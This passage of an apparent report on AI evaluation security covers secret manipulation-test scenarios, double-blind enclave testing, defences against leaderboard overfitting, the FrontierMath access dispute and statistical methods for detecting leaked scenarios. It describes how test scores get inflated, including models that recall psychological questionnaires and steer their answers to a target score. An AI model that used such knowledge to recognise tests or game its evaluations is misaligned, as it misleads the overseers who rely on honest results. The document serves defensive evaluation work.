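Evaluators pilot scenarios to find broken ones and estimate how hard the rest are. Exam boards traditionally collect hundreds of pilot responses per question, which is slow and exposes the questions before they are used for scoring. Duolingo skips the pilot and predicts a new question's difficulty from features such as word frequency. It gives questions less weight in the score when their difficulty is uncertain, and refines the estimates as answers arrive. An evaluator can also give uncertain scenarios less weight, but will have few answers for refining the estimates if each scenario goes to each developer only once. A pilot therefore matters more for a manipulation bank than for Duolingo.

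The evaluator can measure how difficult each scenario is without exposing it, by running it 100 times with each of several open-weight models and keeping the tested model, the target and the judge on its own machines. At a success rate near 50%, 100 runs give a margin of error of about 10 points for each model, which is enough to sort scenarios into easy, medium and hard. People should read a sample of the transcripts to check that the target behaves sensibly and that the judge applies the scoring rule correctly.

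A scenario that every pilot model wins provides little information, because at a success rate of 98% the term P(1 − P) is less than a tenth of its value at 50%. The evaluator should keep some scenarios that every pilot model loses, so that stronger models have room to score higher. Open-weight pilot models are usually weaker than the models the evaluator most wants to test.

Once difficulty is roughly known, the evaluator can assign scenarios to forms much as Barrada, Mazuela and Olea assign questions to layers. For each combination in the grid, the evaluator ranks the six scenarios by difficulty and puts one in each form, changing which form gets the easiest one each time so that the easy scenarios don't all end up together. Difficulty estimates from open-weight models may not hold for frontier models, so forms that were equally hard in the pilot may not be equally hard for frontier models.

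### The exposure log

Georgiadou and colleagues note that item banks for exams usually record how each question was developed, when it was used and when its difficulty was re-estimated. Evaluators also have to log who received each scenario and what they received. The table shows the log for one invented scenario.

| Date | Event | Who received it | Channel | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
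| 3 February | Pilot | Nobody outside the team | Evaluator's own machines | Nothing |
| 10 March | Test of developer A's model | Developer A | Ordinary commercial connection | System prompt and conversation |
| 10 March | Simulated target in the same test | Developer B | Ordinary commercial connection | Target's instructions and conversation |
| 2 April | Human study with developer A's model | 30 participants | Crowdwork platform | Cover story, conversation and debrief |
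| 9 June | Published report | Everyone | Web | One quoted transcript |

By the evening of 10 March, the scenario is no longer a valid test of developer B's models, even though they have never been tested on it. B has learned more about the scenario than A has, because B also has the target's instructions. After 9 June, the evaluator should treat the scenario as exposed to everyone.

Each log entry needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened if a score later looks suspicious, including the exact model version, the number of runs, the retention terms in force that day and which staff had access. The log should also include failed and abandoned runs, because a run that crashes after one message has still sent that message. The program that runs the test should write the entries automatically, because people forget to, especially after a quick trial.

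The log also shows when the bank is running low. Sharpnack and colleagues track an "effective bank size", the size of an evenly used bank with the same spread of use. In their simulations it was about 300 out of a possible 595. The number of unused scenarios left for each developer in each part of the grid is more useful to an evaluator. A developer may have 80 left in total, but if none of them concern health, the evaluator can't assemble another full form.

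### The reserve

Evaluators should keep part of the bank out of all routine testing. If scores on the regular scenarios rise suspiciously, evaluators will need unexposed scenarios of the same kind for comparison, and by then it will be too late to set any aside.

The evaluator should choose the reserve at random from within the grid before the first test. Scenarios left over at the end of the year are unsuitable because people tend to use the best ones first, and the leftovers may be easier, harder or duller. In the bank of 240, reserving one of the six matched forms leaves five routine tests per developer, and reserving two leaves four. The reserve should go through the same offline pilot as the other scenarios, but it should be stored apart from the main bank and be accessible to fewer people.

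Like the rest of the bank, a reserved form is used up for a developer once the evaluator runs it through that developer's servers. Each reserved form therefore allows one check per developer, which is worth saving for a result that would change a release decision.

### When scenarios need human participants

Single use is affordable with simulated targets because a new conversation costs little, but it is harder with human participants. If an evaluator recruited 300 participants for each scenario, one form of 40 scenarios would require 12,000 people. The full bank of 240 would require 72,000, which is more than all of Prolific's active British workers.

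However, an evaluator who wants an average across scenarios doesn't need a precise result for each one. The table again uses an assumed average success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between scenarios.

| Scenarios | Participants per scenario | Total participants | Margin of error on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 12.7 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 6.7 points |
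| 40 | 300 | 12,000 | 6.3 points |

Spreading 1,200 people over 40 scenarios instead of 10 nearly halves the margin of error. Recruiting ten times as many people for the same 40 scenarios hardly reduces it further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which scenarios are in the form. But using 40 scenarios uses up the bank four times as fast, so an evaluator with plenty of participants and few scenarios may prefer a number between 10 and 40. With 40 scenarios, each also gets only 30 people, which is too few to show whether any single scenario has leaked.

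These figures cover only the people who talk to the model. A comparison with static flip cards also needs a control group, which never talks to a model and so exposes nothing to a developer. If the evaluator tests several developers' models on the same form in the same round, one control group is enough for all of them.

The evaluator can also reserve scenarios already tested on people for the safest channels. If 300 people have been through a scenario, its effect on real participants is known, and measuring that again would be expensive. A scenario piloted only on simulated targets is enough for a routine test over an ordinary commercial connection.

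## Testing a developer's model without handing over the test

Every test run through a developer's interface sends the prompts to the developer. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so developers rarely share them, and outside evaluators usually give up their prompts instead. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers which estimated that researchers had sent OpenAI's models 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks, under terms that did not rule out using the items to improve the models.

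### Whom each side has to trust

Rajore and colleagues compare the ways out of this conflict by asking whom each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | The evaluator must trust | The developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface with a no-logging agreement | The developer | Nobody |
| Evaluator's own machines | Nobody | The evaluator |
| A third party's machines | The third party | The third party |
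| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software | The same |
| Cryptography | The mathematics, and usually the developer to follow the protocol | The mathematics, and usually the evaluator to follow the protocol |

A no-logging agreement is the easiest option to arrange and works with models of any size. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say such agreements have "long kept external test prompts confidential". However, the evaluator has no way to check whether prompts have entered the training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that this could still happen by accident, although they don't report a case.

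Manipulation tests need a more careful agreement than most tests, because a prompt that tells a model to scare someone into handing over their savings looks like abuse. If the developer's abuse filters save suspicious conversations for staff to review, a promise not to log ordinary traffic may not cover the test. The agreement should specify what happens to flagged conversations and crash reports. It should also forbid staff from writing similar scenarios for training, since they can do that from memory.

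Cryptography requires the least trust. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers run the model together by exchanging scrambled numbers, and neither side learns the other's data. Rajore and colleagues timed this method on Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model. Each test item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine and 12.3 seconds with cryptography, about 230 times as long. For the full test of 5,153 items, the machines had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. Cryptography is not yet practical for a manipulation test with 40 scenarios, 100 conversations per scenario and ten replies per conversation. Such a test needs 40,000 replies, most of them longer than these items.

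The same items took only 1% longer on secure hardware than on an ordinary machine. The hardware creates an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, so outsiders can check what will happen to their data before they send it.

### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

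Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, on prompts that Google could not see.

1. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Each side can upload a mock version of its material, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The other side writes and debugs its code against this mock interface. If the model uses a standard interface, naming the standard is enough.
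3. Both sides request the attestation and compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but the blacked-out code may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
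6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on. They then shut the enclave down.

In the general design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but in a manipulation test someone also has to read the transcripts to check the judge. The pilot allowed for this, and AVERI, a non-profit institute that ran one of the tests, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinates the steps.

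AVERI's prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before the test. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked revealing anything private.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from an NVIDIA blog post, not from the pilot. Rajore and colleagues' measurements suggest it is about right for language models of a useful size, although the overhead reached 18% on a very small one. In practice, people's time is a greater burden than computing, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

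The pilot had several weaknesses. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the fingerprints matched. The most serious weakness was that Google owned the tested model, provided the cloud, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection of the evaluator assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the evaluator. An evaluator who distrusts the developer should ask for a different company's cloud and an independent verifier, although the developer would then have to send its weights to a competitor's machines.

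The pilot also ran on a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many. Technical isolation has failed at least once, in the OpenAI test of July 2026.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave also sign the result and publish it in a public register, so that users can check that the model they are talking to is the one the auditor tested. Without this check, a developer could send a well-behaved version into the enclave and release a different one.

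### Simulated targets and human participants

AVERI's test needed only prompts and answers, but in a game like MakeMePay, the target has to reply after every message. If the target is GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, the enclave would have to send the conversation out, which it is built to prevent. The evaluator should therefore use an open-weight target that can run inside the enclave. The judge can score the transcripts after the evaluator has decrypted them.

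Human participants can't go inside the enclave. They read the model's messages on their own screens, where they can photograph or copy them, and they learn the method in the debrief. The enclave can still hide the system prompt from participants and the whole study from the developer, but it needs an outgoing channel for the chat.

If the developer worries that someone could use that channel to steal the weights, a limit on the amount of data can prevent this. Ten 300-word replies to each of 1,200 participants come to roughly 20 megabytes of text, while the weights of even a small model take up gigabytes. The evaluator can relay the messages through its own server, so the developer never deals with participants.

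Participants can still leak scenarios. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting a scenario online. The chance that at least one does so is 3% with 30 participants and 26% with 300, which is another reason to spread participants thinly across scenarios. Participants can also leak scenarios by asking a chatbot for help. At the 1% rate of AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues found, 12 of 1,200 participants would paste part of the study into a chatbot, possibly one made by the developer whose model is being tested. Blocking copying and pasting in the chat window would make this harder but would not prevent it.

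An evaluator that has arranged an enclave should therefore use it first for tests with simulated targets, because it can keep those scenarios secret from everyone. Human studies should use scenarios that the evaluator can do without if they leak.

### What a developer can learn from scores alone

A developer can fit its model to a hidden test without seeing the prompts if it can submit many versions and keep the best. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer.

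Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and each uses manipulative tactics in exactly 20% of conversations. The evaluator runs 400 conversations with each version. By chance, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 27 measured rates will be about 16%, two standard deviations below the true rate.

| Versions submitted | Expected score of the version that looks best | True rate |
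|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 20% |
| 27 | 16.0% | 20% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 20% |

The developer can then announce a reduction of a fifth without having improved anything. Using 1,600 conversations per version would halve the error.

If the winning version scored well because of luck in individual conversations, testing it again on the same scenarios will reveal the error. But a version can also win because it happens to handle those particular scenarios well. It will then score well on them again, and only new scenarios will show that it is no better than the rest.

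A developer can do better by combining what it learns from many scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions and receive a score. The attacker submits lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps every list that scores above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random lists, the best single list should score about 52%. By a rough calculation, the majority vote should score about 58%, although it would still get only 50% on new questions. In the paper's own experiment with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack strongly inflated the score on Kaggle's leaderboard without any real improvement.

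The attack would work less well on a manipulation test, because a developer submits a model and can't choose its response to each hidden scenario. But the developer can keep training the versions that scored well and submit again, which repeats the selection.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, gives the developer less information. The evaluator chooses a step size, say 3 percentage points. If a new version beats the best announced score by more than one step, the evaluator announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the best announced score. The hypothetical example below uses a tactic rate, where lower is better.

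| Version | Measured rate | Rate it must beat | Announced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | – | 21% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 18% | 21% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 15% | 18% |

The developer never learns that version 2 scored slightly better than version 1, so it can't build on a difference that may be pure chance. Each new announcement requires a full step of improvement, so the number of announcements is limited, however many versions the developer submits.

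Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows only slowly with the number of submissions, but the guarantee is weak for small tests. For 27 versions and 400 conversations, their theorem ensures with 95% confidence only that the error stays below about 42 percentage points. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take roughly 250,000 conversations. The theorem covers the worst possible developer, and ordinary behaviour is much less damaging. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder barely changed the rankings, because there had been little overfitting in the first place. They suggest that people already follow something like the Ladder when they use a hidden test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best.

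A developer could get around the mechanism by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The evaluator should count submissions from a developer's subsidiaries and contractors as the developer's own.

A more basic limitation for safety tests is that the Ladder never shows when a model has got worse. If version 5 used manipulative tactics in 40% of conversations, the developer would still see "18%". That is harmless in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but unacceptable before a release. Evaluators could use the Ladder for feedback during development, then test the intended release version on scenarios not used for that feedback. They should publish that score in full, along with the number of versions they tested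 before it.

### Sealed exams

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional event that would limit both kinds of leak. The organisers publish the rules in advance, including time limits, output lengths and the scoring method, but keep the tasks, and even their types, secret. Developers submit a frozen model before anyone outside a small committee sees the tasks. The organisers run every model with the same code, publish the scores, and then release the tasks and code so that others can check the results.

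The organisers publish a fingerprint of the encrypted tasks beforehand so that they can prove they haven't changed the tasks. Because of the freeze, each developer gets one attempt. A developer can still try many versions of its model on its own tests, but it can't use scores on this test to choose between them.

The published rules for a manipulation exam might specify a ten-message conversation in English between the model and a target who has a decision to make. The evaluator would keep the domain, the target's character and the behaviour under test secret, and would have to budget for a new version of the exam each time. Deciding whether to release everything is harder for manipulation tests than for maths tests.

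The strongest objection is that the organisers can't enforce the freeze for the models that matter most. They can run an open-weight model themselves, but they have to reach a closed one through its developer's interface and rely on the developer's promise not to change the model during the exam. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that, even with this promise, the organisers can't tell whether the interface secretly passes difficult questions to another model, and recommend reporting results for closed models separately, with lower assurance. That is honest, but it puts most leading models in the lower-assurance group.

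An enclave would deal with much of this objection. The developer could load its frozen model before the exam, and the attestation could include a fingerprint of the weights. Nobody has tried the sealed exam, with or without an enclave. Cruz and Aji also note that a handful of tasks may not represent a model's abilities, and that the exam depends on trustworthy organisers. A national AI safety institute with a scenario bank would be a natural place to start, since it already has staff to guard the scenarios.

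### The dispute over FrontierMath

All these arrangements depend on outsiders knowing who has access to the test. Outsiders lacked this information about FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change and reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's connection to the benchmark.

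Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role.

In the comments on the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised for the lack of transparency and said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would help, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a company that can run a test whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by using the scores to choose between small experimental models. The Ladder is meant to limit this kind of repeated selection.

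None of this shows that OpenAI's score was inflated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the result was genuine, but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Later scores did not settle the matter. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI gave o3-mini a score of over 32%, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, any of which could explain the gap without a leak. But readers, who had believed that no developer had seen the test, could no longer tell which explanation was right.

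Withholding the solutions gives a maths test some protection, because a developer with only the problems still has to solve them. It would do little for a manipulation test, which has no answer key.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Rajore and colleagues suggest a way to check a private test without revealing all of it. The evaluator publishes a sealed fingerprint of every item, and an auditor picks 100 at random to inspect. If 5% of the items were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 100 would be 0.6%. The fingerprints stop the evaluator from swapping in better items for the audit, and an enclave can check that the audited items are the ones it runs. The auditor sees those 100 items, which would be a large part of a bank of 240, so the evaluator should choose an auditor with no ties to a developer.

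Epoch AI now states on its website that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A manipulation evaluator should publish the same kind of statement with its first results, naming who paid for the test and who owns it. For each developer, the evaluator should also list which parts of the test the company has received, when and under what restrictions, and how many versions of the company's models it has scored. Evaluators should refuse any contract that forbids them to publish this, because a developer's promise not to misuse the test is worth little if readers don't know that the developer has it.

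## Detecting which scenarios have been compromised

An exposure log shows which scenarios a developer could have trained on, but not whether any model has learned from them. It also misses leaks that nobody reported, such as a participant's post in a private forum or a breach of a no-logging agreement. To find the scenarios that no longer work, the evaluator has to look for traces of prior knowledge in the results or in the model. Exam boards look for such traces statistically, either by comparing one candidate's answers on secure and suspect questions or by tracking answers to one question across many candidates.

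### Comparing secure and suspect scenarios

The first method belongs to a family called person-fit statistics, which measure how well one candidate's pattern of answers agrees with item response theory. Wang (2016), in *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method*, describes a version designed for leaks. The exam board estimates the candidate's ability from the secure questions alone, because leaked questions would inflate the estimate and so hide the leak. It then predicts the candidate's chance of success, P, on every question. The residual is the actual result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) minus P. The statistic compares the average residuals on the two sets:

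Z = (mean residual on suspect questions − mean residual on secure questions) / √[ΣP(1 − P)/n² over the suspect questions + ΣP(1 − P)/n² over the secure questions]

where n is the number of questions in each set. A large positive Z means that the candidate did better on the suspect questions than ability explains.

With few secure questions, the estimate of ability is rough and Z can be misleading. Wang's own method, predictive checking, allows for this by drawing many plausible ability values from the secure results and using each to simulate a score on the suspect questions. It flags the candidate if fewer than 5% of the simulated scores are at least as high as the real one.

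In Wang's simulations, knowing a question in advance raised the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. The check caught 93% of candidates of average ability when it used 20 secure questions and 20 suspect ones, all of which had leaked. With five of each, it caught 26%. When only 12 of the 20 suspect questions had leaked, it caught 48%. Even when all 20 had leaked, it caught only 35% of candidates two standard deviations above average, because they would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway. Leading AI models may pose the same problem on easy scenarios. In a propensity test, the problem arises with models that almost never manipulate anyone, because they have little room to look better on a leaked scenario.

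The method can indicate that a candidate knew some of the suspect questions, but not which ones. Wang tried to identify single leaked questions by removing each in turn and seeing how the ability estimate changed. This was unreliable because one person's answer to one question carries too little information. It caught a leaked question at most about a third of the time and, in the worst condition, flagged a clean one 51% of the time.

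### How many scenarios the comparison needs

For a model, the secure set consists of new scenarios and the suspect set consists of scenarios the model's developer already has. The evaluator can run both sets in every round because rerunning the old scenarios reveals nothing new to the developer.

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 40 exposed scenarios and 50% of 40 fresh ones, with one run each. If the two sets are equally hard, the standard error of the 20-point gap is

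√(0.7 × 0.3/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.107

or about 11 points. The 95% interval runs from −1 to 41 points, so the result is inconclusive. A gap at least this large in the suspicious direction would appear by chance in about 3% of clean comparisons, and an evaluator who makes the comparison for several developers every few months will eventually see one. With 100 scenarios of each kind, the standard error is about 7 points and the interval runs from 7 to 33.

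Running the same 40 scenarios again does not provide those extra observations. Repeated runs average out chance differences between conversations, but if the exposed set happens to contain a few scenarios that suit this model unusually well, they will suit it on every run. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 20 points between scenarios.

| Runs of each of the 40 + 40 scenarios | Standard error of the gap | Standard error if every run wrongly counts as a new scenario |
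|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 1.1 points |

Running each scenario ten times is well worthwhile, but further runs barely reduce the standard error, which cannot fall below about 4.5 points without more scenarios. An evaluator who treats 4,000 runs as 4,000 scenarios will overestimate the gap's precision fourfold. OpenAI uses a milder form of this shortcut in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), where the confidence intervals reflect repeated attempts at a fixed set of problems. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that such intervals can be too narrow for small sets.

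Reworded copies of a scenario don't count as new scenarios. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical benchmark of 1,100 tasks from 100 patient cases by writing ten variants of each. Results for the same case were strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). By the standard formula for clustered data, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole cases.

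### Watching a question over time

Exam boards use the second method when many candidates answer the same question over weeks or months. Zhang (2014), in *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, proposed testing repeatedly whether a question's statistical behaviour had changed. Cao (2017), in *A Power Study of a Compromised Item Detection Procedure*, examined a later version based on item response theory. It looks at a moving window of the last m candidates who received the question and calculates

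Z = (X − ΣP) / √ΣP(1 − P)

where X is the number of correct answers in the window and each P is the chance of success predicted from that candidate's estimated ability. When the next candidate answers, the window moves along by one and the calculation starts again.

Suppose the last 100 candidates each had a 50% chance of answering the question correctly. The expected number of correct answers is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If 63 answer correctly, Z is 2.6. Whether that should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the exam board will tolerate. Cao counted false alarms by running the procedure on a simulated exam in which nothing had leaked.

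| Alarm when Z exceeds | False-alarm rate with windows of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.9% |
| 2.5 | 4.2% |
| 3.1 | 0.9% |
| 4.0 | 0.04% |

A Z of 2.6 would therefore count as a leak at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. A single test with a cutoff of 2.0 would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. The rate is higher here because the procedure tests many questions repeatedly, and each test could raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

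Cao then leaked 20 of the 400 questions to 70% of later candidates. The procedure detected nearly all the leaked questions, even when the candidates' average ability rose steadily or fluctuated. This matters for AI because each generation of models is usually more capable than the last. An evaluator who watched only the raw success rate would see it rise on almost every scenario and might mistake progress for a leak.

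A 70% leak is easy to detect. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, also simulated slow leaks, in which it took two weeks for half the candidates to learn a question. They fitted a curve to the daily share of wrong answers, rather than using a window, and tested whether it was falling. When leaks began at random times during a 30-day exam period, this method caught 68% of the slow ones and about 99% of the fastest, with false-alarm rates of about 5% or less. Zhang's window method did worse on slow leaks. At a nominal 5% level, it flagged over 70% of clean questions, and with a cutoff strict enough to bring that below 2%, it caught only 37% of the leaked ones.

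Those figures are compatible with Zhang's finding that the method can keep the false alarm rate at any reasonable level. Zhang's result depends on choosing a suitable cutoff, whereas the nominal levels in the comparison don't seem to allow for repeated testing. But the method is still weak at detecting slow leaks, because it compares a window of recent candidates with earlier ones, some of whom may already have known the question.

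Liu and colleagues also applied their method to ten days of results from a working exam, and it flagged 32 of 2,905 questions. They took this as a sign that the exam was fairly secure, which is plausible, but nobody knew which questions had leaked. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 145 flags without any leaks, so the true rate was evidently lower, and the 32 flagged questions may include few leaks or none.

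Response time is another clue, since test takers who already know a question tend to answer faster. Choe, Zhang and Chang (2017), in *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found in simulations that monitoring response times as well as answers caught more leaks with fewer false alarms. *Detecting Compromised Items With Response Times Using a Bayesian Change-Point Approach* (2025) reports a similar benefit. A model's response time, however, depends too much on the servers to be useful. A possible substitute is the number of messages before the model first tries the winning tactic, because a model that has already seen MakeMePay's small-request trick doesn't need to try other tactics first. The evaluator would have to check this measure on models that can't have seen the scenario, since a more capable model may also use the winning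 tactic sooner.

### Tracking one scenario across models

No evaluator will have a window of 100 models, but AI testing has two advantages over exams. The evaluator can examine a single scenario by running one model on it a hundred times. The exposure log also often shows the earliest date on which a model could have learned the scenario, so the evaluator doesn't have to search for the moment of change.

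The evaluator first estimates each model's ability from fresh scenarios, then uses the pilot estimates of difficulty to predict the model's success rate on the suspect scenario. These predictions will be imperfect even without a leak, because models have their own strengths and weaknesses. A gap between the predicted and observed rates is therefore evidence of a leak only if it is large compared with the usual error on fresh scenarios. Suppose the errors on fresh scenarios have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The table shows invented results for one scenario that developer A received before training its third model.

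| Model | Could it have learned the scenario? | Predicted success | Observed success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, first model | No | 35% | 33% | −2 points |
| Developer A, second model | No | 42% | 46% | +4 points |
| Developer A, third model | Yes | 50% | 84% | +34 points |
| Developer B, newest model | No | 51% | 55% | +4 points |

The third model's result is 2.8 standard deviations above the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a clean scenario will produce a result at least that high about once in 430 times. Developer B's equally capable model shows no such jump, so the scenario has not become easier for all models, as it might if the simulated target had changed.

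The jump could still come from real skill. If the scenario involves a landlord and a tenant, A may have trained its model on negotiation in general. The evaluator can test this with another landlord scenario that A has never received. A normal result on the second scenario suggests that the first one leaked. A similar jump could come from either real skill or practice on scenarios of the same type (the distributional route).

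*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies a related exam method, differential item functioning, to existing results from language models. It checks whether a question is easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. For a scenario bank, the groups would be the models that could have seen the scenario and those that could not. With two or three models in each group, the result can flag a scenario for investigation but is rarely enough to determine whether it was compromised.

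In propensity evaluations, the evaluator looks for an unexpected drop instead. A model that uses manipulative tactics in 25% of conversations on fresh scenarios but in only 2% on one published scenario deserves the same scrutiny as developer A's third model.

### Checks that exams do not have

Evaluators can look for traces of a scenario in a model, but which checks they can run depends on what the developer will allow.

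| Check | Access needed | How it can miss a leak | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Developer's cooperation | The data contain a reworded copy | A page mentions the test without describing it |
| Marker string | Ordinary prompts, or word probabilities for a more sensitive check | The leaked copy lacks the marker | The model learned the marker from another page |
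| Training-data test | Word probabilities, from the weights or the interface | The model saw the text once, or reworded | The text is simply predictable |
| Paraphrase or altered details | Ordinary prompts | The learned strategy still works | The change makes the scenario harder |
| Transcript review | Full transcripts, ideally with reasoning and tool use | The model uses what it knows without saying so | The model worked out the tactic itself |

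A marker string is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of a test. A developer can search its data for the code and remove those files. If a later model can complete the code, some file containing it probably reached the training data. When the interface reports the probability the model assigns to a given text, the evaluator can also compare the real marker with 99 random codes of the same form that were kept private. If the model was not trained on the marker, there is a 1% chance that the marker will rank first.

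Markers work for leaked files, but a private test leaks mainly through the developer's own logs, which contain only what the evaluator sent. A marker would therefore have to be in the prompt, where it would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A better option is to vary arbitrary but natural-looking details for each developer, such as the tenant's flat number and street name. If a later model can supply the street name when given the rest of the scenario, this shows that the scenario leaked and which developer's copy it came from. This extends the check with substituted fund names to unpublished scenarios.

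Training-data tests look for signs that a model has trained on a scenario's full text. A language model usually assigns very low probability to a few words in any new passage, and to fewer in a passage it has trained on. The evaluator compares these probabilities for the suspect scenarios and for unreleased ones by the same writers from the same period, because otherwise the test may only detect differences in style or date. A scenario that appears once among trillions of words of training data changes the probabilities only slightly, if at all, so an average over 40 scenarios is more informative than any single result, though it can't show which of the 40 leaked. The test also has a serious weakness for manipulation evaluations. A developer can reward a model for winning a scenario without training it to reproduce the scenario's text, and the test will then miss the training even though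 the model's success rate has risen.

Evaluators who can't see a model's word probabilities can ask it what it knows about the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a given score. A model that knows the judge's rules could do the same on a propensity test. Popular questionnaires appear on many more web pages than a scenario from one paper's appendix, so failure to recall the scenario is much weaker evidence that the model never saw it.

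Paraphrase tests are the easiest to run, but their results are easy to overinterpret. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when doctors changed case details that should not have affected the advice, but none of the models showed signs of having learned the published cases. A fall in performance after rewording may therefore mean only that the model is easily distracted. Running the same test on an older model that can't have seen the scenario provides the necessary control.

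Evaluators can learn more by changing the detail that a leaked strategy depends on. In MakeMePay, they could instruct the mark to ignore requests for small change but consider a serious appeal for a larger sum. A model that keeps asking for two or three dollars after several refusals is probably following a strategy it learned before the evaluation. If the model adapts, it may still know the leaked strategy, but its score no longer depends on it.

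### Contaminating a model on purpose

If any of these checks detects no leak, there may be none, or the check may not work. Wu and colleagues addressed this by deliberately contaminating two systems and testing whether they could detect the contamination. They had published 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the published cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt. They also trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small open-weight medical model, on 330 published examples, going through the set four times.

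Both systems scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern, and across those models, public and private scores correlated at 0.95. Wu and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the published cases is "readily detectable".

This is convincing for heavy contamination, but much less so for a model trained on a few cases that appeared once in a web crawl, because both artificial systems had far more help. A high correlation between public and private scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it would stay high even if every model had gained a few points on the public cases.

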